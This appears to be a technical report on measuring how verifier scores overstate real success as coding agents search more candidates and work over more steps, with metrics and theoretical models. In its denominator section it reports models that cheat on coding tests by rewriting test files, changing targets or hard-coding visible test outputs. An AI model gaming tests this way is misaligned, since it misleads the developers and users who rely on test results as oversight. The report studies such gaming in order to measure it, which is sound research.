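# Measuring how far verifier scores depart from ground truth as agents search more and work longer

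## Verifiers, search and agent loops

A coding agent is a language model that works on a program by issuing commands, reading their output and deciding what to do next. For example, an agent might be fixing a bug in a large project. At each step it proposes eight edits, a script runs the project's tests on each, and the agent continues from the edit that passes the most tests. After fifty steps, every test passes. By then the tests have been used to score 400 edits and choose which fifty to keep. The bug may still be there, because the tests check only certain behaviors on certain inputs, and an edit that handles only those inputs scores as well as one that fixes the bug.

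Fifty steps is an ordinary length for such a run. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) ran MiniMax-M2.7 on 500 bug-fixing tasks and counted an average of 46 steps per run. The two models tested on command-line tasks in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) took about 65 and 70. Both papers study agents that choose among several candidate actions before each step, roughly as in the example. Only a few studies, mostly recent, examine how far verifier approval departs from real success under this kind of search.

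### What a verifier measures

A verifier is anything that scores or accepts an agent's work. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) represents it as a function that takes a problem and an attempt and returns a number between 0 and 1. That number may come from a test suite, a model trained to predict whether work is correct, a general-purpose language model instructed to judge the work, or, for a robot, a physics simulator.

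A verifier's score is meant to show whether an attempt solves the problem, but practical verifiers measure only a proxy for that. Unit tests, which compare a piece of code's output with the expected output, cover a limited set of inputs. A trained scoring model inherits the faults of its labels. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) labeled a solution correct whenever its final answer was right, so the training data included some solutions with flawed reasoning labeled as correct. A language-model judge often has to estimate what an action will do before it runs. *Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) trained such a judge to compare shell commands, then used another model to sort the clear mistakes the judge still made. Two thirds were about what a command would do or whether it could run in the current environment.

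It therefore helps to distinguish the proxy verifier from the gold label. The proxy verifier is what the search, or the agent itself, optimizes against. The gold label is the best available judgment of whether the work is correct, and it is kept out of the search. A test suite can serve as either. In the opening example, the tests are the proxy. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiment, the benchmark's tests were the gold label, because a language model chose the actions and the tests only scored the finished work.

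A proof checker is a program that examines every step of a formal proof and accepts only valid proofs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call this kind of verifier an oracle. With an oracle, search is safe at any scale. If the checker fails to confirm a good proof, perhaps because it ran out of time, the agent only has to try again. Somebody still has to judge whether the formal statement captures the original problem, though, and no such checker exists for most agent tasks. Tests, scoring models and judges all let through some false positives, which are outputs that the verifier accepts but that are wrong according to the gold label, and drawing more samples does not help distinguish them from real successes.

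Verifiers also differ in what they return. Stroebl and colleagues separate ranking, which picks the best of several candidates, from verification in the strict sense, which accepts or rejects each candidate against a standard. The difference has practical consequences, since a ranker returns a winner even when all eight candidates are wrong. Kang and colleagues compared three ways for a language model to do the picking:

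- Listwise: the judge sees all the candidates at once and names one. This takes a single call to the model.
- Pointwise: the judge scores each candidate separately, which takes eight calls for eight candidates. The scores then have to be comparable across actions with quite different purposes.
- Pairwise: the judge compares two candidates at a time, and the winner is the one with the best record. Comparing every pair among eight takes 28 calls.

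A listwise judge picks the best candidate from a list without rating whether any of them is correct. To measure how often the judge would rate the work correct, an experimenter has to prompt it for that rating separately.

### Choosing among candidates

The simplest search is best-of-n, which generates n complete candidates, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring one. For an agent, a candidate is a trajectory, the full record of its actions, observations and outputs on one attempt. Whole-trajectory search applies best-of-n to trajectories by running the task n times from the start and picking one finished run. The verifier's input varies with the task. In *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026), a judge chose among three runs by comparing only their final answers on search tasks and only their final code changes on one set of programming tasks. It compared the complete records on command-line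 tasks, where there was no self-contained set of changes to extract.

The benefit of whole-trajectory search depends on the judge. In Zou and colleagues' runs, MiniMax-M2.7 solved 75.5% of tasks in a single attempt. At least one of three attempts succeeded on 82.2% of tasks, which is the score a perfect judge would have reached. When the same model acted as judge and chose among its own three attempts, it scored 75.9%, a gain too small to distinguish from noise.

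In per-step search, the agent proposes several actions at each step of a run, a verifier picks one to execute, and the agent sees the result before proposing again. The benefit of more candidates depends largely on how well the verifier chooses among them. Kang and colleagues tried per-step search with a small model that solved 50.0% of its command-line tasks unaided. When the same model also served as a listwise judge, it solved 49.3% with four candidates per step and 51.0% with eight. When the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol judged the small model's proposals instead, the success rate rose to 64.6% with four and 68.0% with eight.

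In most of these systems, the rejected candidates never run. Bhandari and colleagues point out that an agent working on somebody's own computer has only one environment, so it cannot try eight actions and go back. A script can apply a code edit, run the tests and undo the edit, but a sent email is harder to undo. When undoing an action is impractical, the verifier has to predict its consequences, so it can be wrong in more ways than a verifier that inspects finished work.

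In beam search, the verifier scores all the partial attempts at each checkpoint and keeps the best few, and each survivor then branches into several continuations. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method with three settings: how many partial attempts survive (the beam width), how many continuations each survivor gets (the branching factor), and how many steps pass between checks. The interval between checks can range from a single step, which gives ordinary beam search, to the whole attempt, which gives best-of-n. The per-step search that agents use is beam search with a beam width of one.

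Chen and colleagues illustrate the effect of frequent checking with a monkey at a typewriter. The monkey has 26 keys and must type a particular ten-letter word, and the checker is perfect. If the checker looks only at finished ten-letter strings, the monkey needs about 26^10 attempts on average, or 141 trillion. If the checker confirms each letter before the monkey moves on, the monkey needs about 260 keystrokes. Frequent checking speeds up the search just as much when the checker is wrong, so a checker with one incorrect letter leads the monkey to a misspelled word just as quickly.

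Whole-trajectory search with eight complete runs of fifty steps generates 400 actions, as does per-step search with one run of fifty steps and eight proposals at each step. In whole-trajectory search the verifier chooses once among eight finished runs, whereas in per-step search it chooses fifty times among unfinished ones, and each choice determines where the next eight proposals start. Researchers therefore have to state the search budget, meaning the number of candidates the verifier chooses among, both per step and in total.

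An agent can also choose between candidate actions on only a small fraction of its steps. Zou and colleagues trained a small verifier that scores each proposed action and requests alternatives only when the score is low. It did so on 3.4% of steps, or one or two per run, and the success rate rose from 75.5% to 77.2% at 9% extra cost. When MiniMax-M2.7 instead compared its own candidates at every step, the success rate was 75.3% and the cost was more than three times that of running without search.

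### Selection and revision

An agent can also improve its work without choosing among candidates. It runs the tests, reads which ones failed, changes the code and runs them again. Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* distinguishes selection from this kind of feedback process, which it calls control. A selection process can try and discard any number of options, and only the final pick matters. A controller, such as a guided missile, gets one path and steers by feedback, and every decision changes which options are open later. Demski adds that the most powerful controllers known have a search inside them, as a chess program does when it examines thousands of moves in order to play one. An agent that searches at each step works the same way. The candidates it rejects have no effect beyond the computation they used, but each one it accepts changes the environment it has to keep working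 in.

An agent can also revise whole attempts. In the version Kang and colleagues call sequential refinement, a model summarizes the previous run and the agent starts over with that summary. Unlike in best-of-n, where the runs are independent, the agent can learn from earlier mistakes.

Over-optimization, which is search that raises the proxy score while real success stalls or falls, is harder to measure when agents revise their work. An agent that reads test failures and edits until they disappear is optimizing against the tests, even though no verifier chose between two candidates. It may fix the underlying fault, or it may add a special case for each failing input. An agent can therefore optimize the proxy score through feedback even with a search budget of one candidate per step, and this is harder to count than selection among candidates.

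### Whether approval drifts from success

Researchers found that verifier scores depart from ground truth on single answers before they looked for the same effect in agents. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues reported that using a trained verifier to choose from a larger pool of math solutions improved results up to a point, then made them worse. They suggested that a large enough search turns up wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) named the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* and measured it by comparing the scores of proxy models with those of a fixed gold model. Neither study involved an agent that acts, sees the result and acts again.

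Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the problem in terms of search, where optimization magnifies small differences between the stated goal and the intended one.

In agent loops, the gap (the verifier's success rate minus the gold success rate on the same outputs) may widen as the agent considers more candidates per step or as tasks take more steps. When both increase, the gap may widen by more than either change would produce alone, and it matters whether the two effects simply add. Suppose the gap is 2 percentage points on short tasks without search, 5 on short tasks with eight candidates per step, and 6 on long tasks without search. If the effects add, the gap on long tasks with eight candidates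 should be 9 points (2 + 3 + 4). A measured gap of 20 points would mean that search and task length each increase the other's effect on the gap.

There is reason to expect verifier errors to compound over a long run, because each further choice is another chance to select a flawed candidate, and later candidates build on any mistake that was accepted. But a bad edit at step ten may cause a crash at step thirty, and the agent may then find and repair it. Search can also shorten the run, leaving fewer chances for error. In Bhandari and colleagues' experiment, one model averaged 70 turns without search, 41 with four candidates per turn and 34 with eight. An experimenter who raises the number of candidates therefore changes the number of steps at the same time.

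The closest existing test in a multi-step loop comes from robotics. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a robot policy propose up to 75 short sequences of movements at each choice. A simulator with deliberate errors scored them, and the robot followed the highest-scoring one for five control steps before choosing again, in episodes of at most 200 steps. The experimenters then rescored each chosen movement in an accurate simulator. When the task was to place a frying pan, going from 5 candidates to 75 raised the faulty simulator's score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the accurate simulator's score for the same movements fell from just above zero to just below it.

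That task is one of several that Khattar and colleagues selected because they show the effect, and each setting was run for only ten episodes. Across all 60 cases, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 with the faulty simulators still raised the safe completion rate from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% with an accurate simulator. More search therefore helped on average but did harm on some tasks. The experiment did not vary task length, so it doesn't show the joint effect of more search and longer tasks.

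A pass rate is the share of tasks on which a verifier approved the result. If pass rates exceeded true success rates by a steady few points, readers could subtract the difference. If the gap grows with search and task length, a correction measured on short tasks with one attempt each will be too small for long tasks with heavy search. Those are also the tasks where people have the least other evidence. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) observes that once agents write more code than developers can review, the test suite is the only oversight left. Suppose two systems both pass 90% of tasks on the same tests, one with single attempts and the other by using those tests to choose among eight attempts. There is no good reason to assume their programs work equally often. The comparison is fairer when the tests behind the published figure were not used in the search, though such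 tests can also have false positives.

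## Choosing the number that expresses the gap

Suppose an agent submits one output for each of 100 tasks. The proxy verifier accepts or rejects each output, and so does the gold label. With invented counts, the results might look like this:

| Agent A | Gold accepts | Gold rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Verifier rejects | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

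The verifier approves 80 of 100 outputs and 65 of the 100 are right, so the gap is 15 percentage points. Of the 80 approved outputs, 60 are right, so precision among approved outputs is 75%. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) defines the false positive rate as the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts, which here is 20 out of 35, or 57%. This rate is easy to confuse with the share of approved outputs that are wrong, which is 20 out of 80, or 25%.

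Suppose a weaker agent, B, attempts the same tasks with the same verifier. The verifier approves 20 correct outputs and 10 wrong ones, and rejects 5 correct outputs and 65 wrong ones.

| Measure | Calculation | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold success rate | right outputs ÷ all outputs | 65% | 25% |
| Gap | approval rate − gold success rate | 15 points | 5 points |
| Precision among approved | right and approved ÷ approved | 75% | 67% |
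| False positive rate | wrong and approved ÷ wrong | 57% | 13% |

Agent A has higher gold success and precision, while agent B has a smaller gap and a lower false positive rate. B's gap is small mainly because the verifier approves so little of its work. Most people would rather have agent A, but they would choose B if they compared only the gaps.

The false positive rate depends heavily on the agent as well as the verifier. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 language models on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, with the original tests as the verifier and a larger test suite as the gold label. The false positive rate ran from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o, and it rose almost in step with the models' ability. A rate measured with one agent is therefore a poor guide to the same verifier's errors with another.

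The gap has a different weakness because opposite errors cancel out. It equals the number of false positives minus the number of right outputs rejected, divided by the total number of outputs, or (20 − 5) ÷ 100 for agent A. If the verifier had rejected 20 right outputs instead of 5, it would have approved 65 outputs, the same as the number that were right. The gap would then have been zero, even though 40 of the 100 verdicts were wrong.

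*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) avoids the cancellation by assuming that the verifier never rejects correct work. The gap is then the approval rate times the share of approved outputs that are wrong. It can still grow while precision and the gold success rate both improve. If approval rises from 40% to 80% and the wrong share falls from 25% to 20%, the gap widens from 10 points to 16, even though the gold success rate rises from 30% to 64%. The gap can also shrink while precision collapses. The paper is about training a model on a verifier's verdicts, but the same arithmetic applies to search.

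Gold success also depends on what happens to rejected outputs. If agent A withholds them, its users receive 60 correct outputs instead of 65. Iyengar measured this loss for a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug-fixing tasks. With one attempt per task, the agent solved 32.5%. Withholding every fix that a language-model judge scored below 0.5 cut that to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again.

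The verifier's records alone are not enough to calculate any of these measures. Moya and colleagues prove that, without outside information about correctness, a complete log of a training run looks the same whether or not the approved outputs include errors. Precision is the easiest of the four to estimate because it requires gold labels only for a sample of approved outputs. Estimating the gap or the gold success rate also requires labels for rejected outputs. With labels only for approved outputs, an experimenter can still set an upper limit on the gap, equal to the share of all outputs that are false positives.

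### Three meanings of divergence

Researchers use "divergence" for three different results: the verifier overstates success, search gains less than perfect selection would, or real success falls as search grows. All three appear in these invented figures for an agent that makes k complete attempts at each task and submits the one the verifier scores highest:

| Attempts (k) | Verifier approves the chosen attempt | Chosen attempt is right (best@k) | At least one attempt is right (pass@k) |
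|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| 8 | 90% | 68% | 85% |
| 64 | 98% | 64% | 94% |

When the agent makes eight attempts instead of one, the gap grows from 10 points to 22, and the agent falls 17 points short of perfect selection. But it also solves 8 more tasks in every hundred. Search does harm only between 8 and 64 attempts, where the share of right answers drops from 68% to 64%. Someone who took a growing gap as proof of harm would have stopped at one attempt and missed the additional solved tasks.

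The column headings follow Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*. If each attempt at a task succeeds independently with probability p, then for that task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The formula has to be applied to each task before averaging. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct has an average success rate of 27% per attempt on 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Applying the formula to that average predicts that ten attempts would solve 96% of the problems. Applying it to each problem's own success rate and then averaging gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

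In practice an experimenter has n recorded attempts at a task, of which c are right, and estimates

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain no right attempt. If 2 of 16 attempts are right, a random four include a right one 45% of the time.

Best@k depends on the verifier as well. For a single task and scores without ties, Iyengar derives

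best@k = k · p · E[H(Y)^(k−1)].

Y is the verifier's score for a randomly drawn right attempt, H(Y) is the probability that another attempt scores lower, and E is the average over Y. A right attempt is selected if the other k − 1 all score lower, and any of the k attempts could be the one selected. Two extreme cases help to check the formula. If the scores are random, the average is 1/k and best@k equals p, so searching more doesn't help. If every right attempt outscores every wrong one, best@k equals pass@k. A verifier that scores some kind of wrong attempt above right ones can push best@k below p.

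Pan and colleagues' coding agent solved 20.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt. With 16 attempts, pass@k was 42.8% and best@k was 32.0%, so their trained verifier captured 11.4 of the 22.2 points available, or about half. The share was similar at eight attempts (9.2 of 17.2 points). That leaves a lot of room for a better verifier, but best@k was still rising at 16 attempts, so these results show no sign that search did harm. The figures between one attempt and 16 are averages over random subsets of the same 16 runs, which makes the curve look smoother than 16 independent experiments would.

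Holding the attempts fixed and changing the verifier isolates the quality of selection. *SWE-World* (2026) did this with three verifiers on the same benchmark. The agent solved 55.0% of tasks with one attempt. When a verifier chose among eight attempts, it solved 68.2% with the best verifier and 59.4% and 59.6% with the other two. Pass@k was identical in all three cases, so the differences came entirely from selection. It also helps to report the result of random choice. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), random choice among 16 attempts solved 22.6% of tasks for one model and perfect choice solved 51.4%, so a verifier could improve on random choice by at most 28.8 percentage points.

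Pass@k, usually called an upper bound, depends on the accuracy of the gold label. It counts a task as solved if the gold label marks at least one attempt correct, so more attempts give more chances for a wrong one to be marked correct. At large k, some of the gap between best@k and pass@k may come from errors in the gold label.

To show that search does harm, an experimenter has to show that gold success falls. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example of a gap without harm. If a verifier scores every candidate at its true quality plus a constant, its scores are always too high, but it still ranks the candidates correctly, so more search can't systematically hurt.

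Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) use the same reasoning in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained a model to answer medical questions using scores from a weaker language-model judge, and every 20 steps had a stronger judge grade the model's answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 points to 44, but they don't interpret its size because one judge may be stricter than the other. A constant difference in strictness can't explain why one score fell while the other rose, but changes in the stronger judge's errors as the outputs changed could, so they also checked which grading criteria the weaker judge was over-crediting. These were training runs, but the same test works for search, with the number of candidates in place of training steps.

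The two-by-two table also shows when the gold success rate falls. If the verifier never rejects correct work, gold success equals the approval rate times precision, so it falls when precision drops by a larger factor than approval rises. For example, if approval rises from 80% to 90% while precision drops from 75% to 65%, gold success falls from 60% to 58.5%.

The baseline used to measure the fall matters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a definition by Laidlaw and colleagues under which a proxy counts as hackable only if optimizing it leaves true performance worse than the starting policy's. In the invented figures above, 64 attempts do worse than eight but still better than one. This is over-optimization as this report uses the term, but it would not meet Laidlaw and colleagues' condition. The comparison with eight attempts is the useful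 one for setting a search budget.

### Which outputs to count

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, had to choose a denominator when they measured how often models cheat. In their main environment, a model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. It writes its answer in one file and can also edit a second file, which contains the test. Cheating is easy to identify because the experimenters also check the answer against the original problem. One trained model rewrote the test to accept anything, and another changed the target to a number it could reach.

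They then tested the trained models on HumanEval, with up to three visible tests per exercise and the rest hidden. They calculated the rate of confirmed cheating only among solutions that passed the visible tests. A solution that fails those tests has neither solved the exercise nor exploited the tests, so it provides no information about cheating. If the denominator included all solutions, a model that failed every visible test would have a cheating rate of zero, the same as a model that solved every exercise without cheating. The rate rose from 4% before training to 41% after it for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Qwen3-8B reached 17%.

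The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose one model passes the visible tests on 10 of 100 exercises and cheats on 5 of those 10, while another passes on 80 and cheats on 16 of those. The weaker model cheats less as a share of all solutions (5% against 16%) but far more as a share of passing solutions (50% against 20%). The 50% better describes how the weaker model gets its passes, but it is a very rough estimate because it is based on only ten solutions.

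Counting only approved outputs makes it hard to compare search budgets, because the set of approved outputs changes with the budget. Suppose the verifier approves outputs on 50 tasks when it sees one candidate per task, and 45 are right, which is 90% precision. With eight candidates it also approves outputs on 30 harder tasks, of which 15 are right. Precision falls to 75% (60 of 80), even though nothing has changed on the original 50 tasks and 15 more approved outputs are right. An experimenter can check for this by also computing precision on only the tasks approved at both budgets.

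Reporting both denominators is often best. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the average difference between a biased and an unbiased score over all outputs, along with the share of high-scoring outputs that use a known shortcut. It treats the point where both emerge as the start of reward hacking.

A solution that passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones is a false positive, but Khalifa and colleagues warn that this does not by itself prove gaming. In one example, which they count as cheating, a function that should sum the squares of a list returns 6 for [1, 2, 3] and 14 for [1, 4, 9], the two visible tests, and 0 for everything else. In another, which they count as an ordinary bug, a function for adding up time intervals makes a mistake when intervals overlap, and the visible tests happen not to catch it.

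To separate the two at scale, they had a language model read each solution along with the tests. Its agreement with human annotators, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the cheating rates also contain some error. The gap, precision, and the difference between visible and hidden pass rates that Zhao and colleagues use for long coding tasks all count both kinds of failure. The distinction may not matter to a user who receives a broken program, but it should matter to a developer deciding what to fix, because better test coverage that might catch an ordinary bug won't stop an agent from rewriting the test file.

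### Scores on a continuous scale

Many verifiers return a score rather than a pass or fail verdict. Cut-offs convert the scores to pass or fail, so the results still fit in a two-by-two table of verifier against ground truth. For example, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) classifies a program as a hack when its proxy test score is at or above one threshold and its gold test score is at or below another.

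How often a scoring model accepts wrong answers depends on the threshold. Iyengar examined 19 trained scoring models on answers from two Llama models to 500 mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger Llama model's wrong answers more often than the smaller one's. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the difference disappeared, with only 9 of the 19 accepting the larger model's wrong answers more often. The scoring models had been giving higher scores to all of the larger model's answers, both right and wrong.

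Subtracting a gold score from a proxy score makes sense only if both are on the same scale. As Wahi points out, changing the proxy's units or its zero point changes the gap. For example, if a judge's scores average 7.2 out of 10 and 60% of the outputs are right, dividing the average by ten gives a gap of 12 points. That gap is meaningful only if a 7 from this judge means a 70% chance of being right, which may not have been checked.

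Scoring models trained on comparisons have no natural zero, because adding a constant to every score leaves every preference unchanged. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted each model's scores so that outputs from the original language model averaged zero, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. They also rescaled the proxy scores to match the gold model's degree of confidence on a separate set of comparisons. With these adjustments, both curves start at zero and show improvement over no search. Best-of-n still picks the same candidate because the order of the scores stays the same. Wahi similarly suggests reporting how much the gap has changed from its starting value, along with the proxy and gold scores themselves.

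Calibration gives scores a common scale with a clear meaning. A verifier is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 are right. The average score of the submitted outputs minus their gold success rate is then a gap in percentage points. A calibration check has to cover the outputs that search selects. The highest of 64 scores usually comes from the top of the range, where there may be few candidates, so a verifier can be well calibrated on the whole pool and still be badly overconfident about its picks. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, therefore measured calibration on the chosen answers as well as on all candidates. They plotted the verifier's confidence in its best-of-64 picks against how often those picks were right.

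Rank measures don't depend on the scale of the scores. A common one, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. For search, the two outputs should be attempts at the same task, since those are what the verifier chooses between. Iyengar found an AUC of 0.79 for a coding verifier when comparing attempts across all tasks, but 0.75 within tasks. The first figure was higher partly because the verifier gave higher scores to easier tasks, which doesn't help it choose among eight attempts at one task. AUC also can't show whether a verifier overstates success, since adding 0.2 to every score leaves it unchanged.

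### Which number answers which question

| Question | Number to report |
|---|---|
| How far does the approval rate overstate real success? | Gap |
| How likely is an approved output to be right? | Precision among approved |
| How often does the verifier accept this agent's wrong outputs? | False positive rate |
| How much could a better verifier gain from the same attempts? | pass@k minus best@k |
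| How often does the agent get approval by cheating? | Confirmed cheating as a share of approved outputs |
| Does more search help or hurt? | Gold success rate at each search budget |

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, advises against pooling different measures of reward hacking into one rate. It recommends that researchers state what they counted, how many independent runs they made and what rule they used to identify exploits.

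A report with room for only one result about search should give the gold success rate at each budget. Publishing all four counts from the two-by-two table at each budget is better, because readers can then calculate the gap, precision and false positive rate. Pass@k also requires gold labels for the attempts the verifier did not select, so with eight attempts per task it takes eight times as many labels.

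## What theory predicts as samples and steps increase

Suppose an agent may try a task up to K times and stops as soon as the verifier accepts an output. On each try it produces a correct output that the verifier accepts with probability a, or a wrong output that the verifier accepts with probability q. Otherwise the verifier rejects the output. If the tries are independent, all K fail with probability (1 − a − q)^K, so

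pass rate = 1 − (1 − a − q)^K.

Whichever try ends the search, the accepted output is correct with probability a/(a + q). That is the precision among approved outputs, and it does not depend on K. Multiplying the two gives

gold success rate = [a/(a + q)] · [1 − (1 − a − q)^K].

With a = 0.20 and q = 0.05, the results are:

| Tries allowed (K) | Pass rate | Gold success rate | Gap | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
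| 1 | 25.0% | 20.0% | 5.0 points | 80% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 46.3% | 11.6 points | 80% |
| 10 | 94.4% | 75.5% | 18.9 points | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% | 20 points | 80% |

Going from one try to ten nearly quadruples both the gap and gold success, although the verifier is no worse at judging any single output. Iyengar proves the same formula for an agent that makes all K attempts and submits a random accepted one, and shows that false positives reduce success only slightly when K is small. If this verifier had no false positives and the same a, three tries would solve 48.8% of tasks, only about 2.5 points more than in the table, and ten tries would solve 89.3%, about 14 points more.

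Extra tries never lower gold success in this model. False positives only cap it, which is the resampling limit that Stroebl and colleagues describe. So if gold success falls as K rises in an experiment with a pass-or-fail verifier, one of the model's assumptions must be wrong. Independence is an obvious one to doubt, because an agent that reads the test failures before trying again may learn to satisfy the tests without fixing the bug.

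Precision can fall as K rises if the ratio of a to q is lower on some tasks than on others. Suppose that half the tasks are easy (a = 0.60) and half are hard (a = 0.02), with q = 0.05 for both:

| Tries allowed (K) | Pass rate | Gold success rate | Gap | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 31% | 5 points | 86% |
| 10 | 76% | 54% | 22 points | 71% |
| 100 | 100% | 60% | 40 points | 60% |

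With one try, most approvals come from easy tasks, where 92% of approved outputs are right. The agent soon finishes those, so nearly all later approvals come from hard tasks, where only 29% are right. Switching models may not help much with the hard tasks. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the rates at which Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B solved the same math problems, so mostly the same problems are hard for both.

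### Chaining steps together

Now suppose a task consists of several steps, each with a = 0.20 and q = 0.05, and the agent gets K tries at each. The verifier approves the run if it accepts an output at every step. The run is correct only if every accepted output is correct. If the steps are independent, the single-step rates multiply:

| Steps | Approved (K = 10) | Correct (K = 10) | Approved (K = 20) | Correct (K = 20) | Precision |
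|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 75% | 99.7% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 56% | 6% | 97% | 10% | 11% |
| 30 | 18% | 0.02% | 91% | 0.11% | 0.12% |

With ten tries per step, the gap grows from 19 points at one step to a peak of 53 at seven steps, then shrinks to 50 at ten and 18 at thirty. It shrinks because the verifier approves fewer runs, even though almost none of the runs it still approves at thirty steps are correct. Precision is a more useful measure because it keeps falling, with each extra step multiplying it by 0.8. A plot of the gap alone could wrongly suggest that the verifier works better on the longest tasks.

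In this model, the effect of extra search depends on task length. Going from 10 tries to 20 widens the gap by one point on a one-step task and by 73 points on a thirty-step task. On the long task, the extra tries mostly help finish runs that would have stalled at some step, and nearly all of those runs already contain an undetected mistake.

The accuracy of these numbers depends on the assumption that errors are independent. The model also assumes that a wrong step ruins the run without making any later step harder to pass, but in real projects an early mistake often causes a visible failure later. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task agents, calls independent errors a useful null model, not a confirmed law. An experimenter should therefore fit the model to measured results before extrapolating.

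### Picking the highest score

Many verifiers return a score, and the search keeps the candidate with the highest one. Suppose each score is the candidate's true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. Even if the noise averages zero and all n candidates are equally good, the highest score will exceed the true quality by about

σ · √(2 ln n).

The approximation σ√(2 ln n), where σ is the standard deviation of the verifier's noise, somewhat overestimates the average highest noise among n candidates. For normally distributed noise, it gives 2.4σ for 16 candidates and 3.0σ for 100, while the exact averages are 1.8σ and 2.5σ. Because search favors candidates whose noise is high, the verifier overstates the quality of those selected even if it is unbiased on candidates in general. This inflation is harmless when the candidates are equally good, but it does harm when it raises the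 scores of wrong candidates more than those of correct ones.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use this effect to estimate how wide a beam search should be. They assume that one of the n candidates is correct, that its true quality exceeds the others' by D, and that all the scores have the same independent noise. The best of the n − 1 wrong candidates gets a bonus of about σ√(2 ln(n − 1)) from being the highest of many. The correct candidate is a single draw, so it gets no bonus on average. The bonus exceeds D once n passes

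1 + exp(D²/2σ²).

That limit is between 2 and 3 candidates if D equals σ, about 8 if D is 2σ, and about 91 if D is 3σ. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much wider search.

Dalal and colleagues tested this with three small language models on 5,975 reasoning questions in ten subjects, using beam widths from 1 to 4. At width k, they generated k continuations of each of the k surviving partial solutions, so at width 4 there were 16 candidates to score per step. One scorer was perplexity, which measures how predictable a model's text is under its own probabilities. The other was a process reward model, trained to estimate whether each intermediate step is correct.

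| Model | Perplexity, width 1 → 4 | Process reward model, width 1 → 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

The process reward model raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points, while perplexity produced no real gain and lowered accuracy by up to 5.4 points. The contrast between scorers is convincing, but the losses are less certain. Llama's accuracy at width 4 has a standard error of 3.4 points, so its drop is only about one and a half times the combined error of the two accuracies being compared. The experiment also doesn't test the formula's numerical predictions, because nobody measured D or σ. With the process reward model, accuracy was highest at the widest beam tried, so there was no turning point to compare with a prediction.

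Competing candidates can have nearly equal scores. On one biology question, perplexity scoring chose a wrong path over the correct one by 0.009. In 44% of 2,770 biology choices, the top two scores were less than 0.1 apart. Dalal and colleagues suggest checking these margins in a small pilot, which needs no gold labels, and then comparing widths 1 and 2 on questions with known answers.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that only one candidate is correct, which Dalal and colleagues defend as the hardest case for search. But if only one of n candidates is correct, a random choice finds it 1/n of the time, and under their noise model a scorer that favors it at all will beat that rate at any n. The formula's limit is roughly where the correct candidate stops being the favorite, not where searching does worse than not searching.

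In practice, drawing more candidates usually yields more correct ones, so selection inflates the best correct score too. If one candidate in ten is correct, the best wrong score is inflated by about 1.5σ more than the best correct score at n = 10. This gap shrinks to 0.9σ at n = 100 and 0.6σ at n = 10,000, so any fixed quality advantage D of the correct candidates eventually outweighs it.

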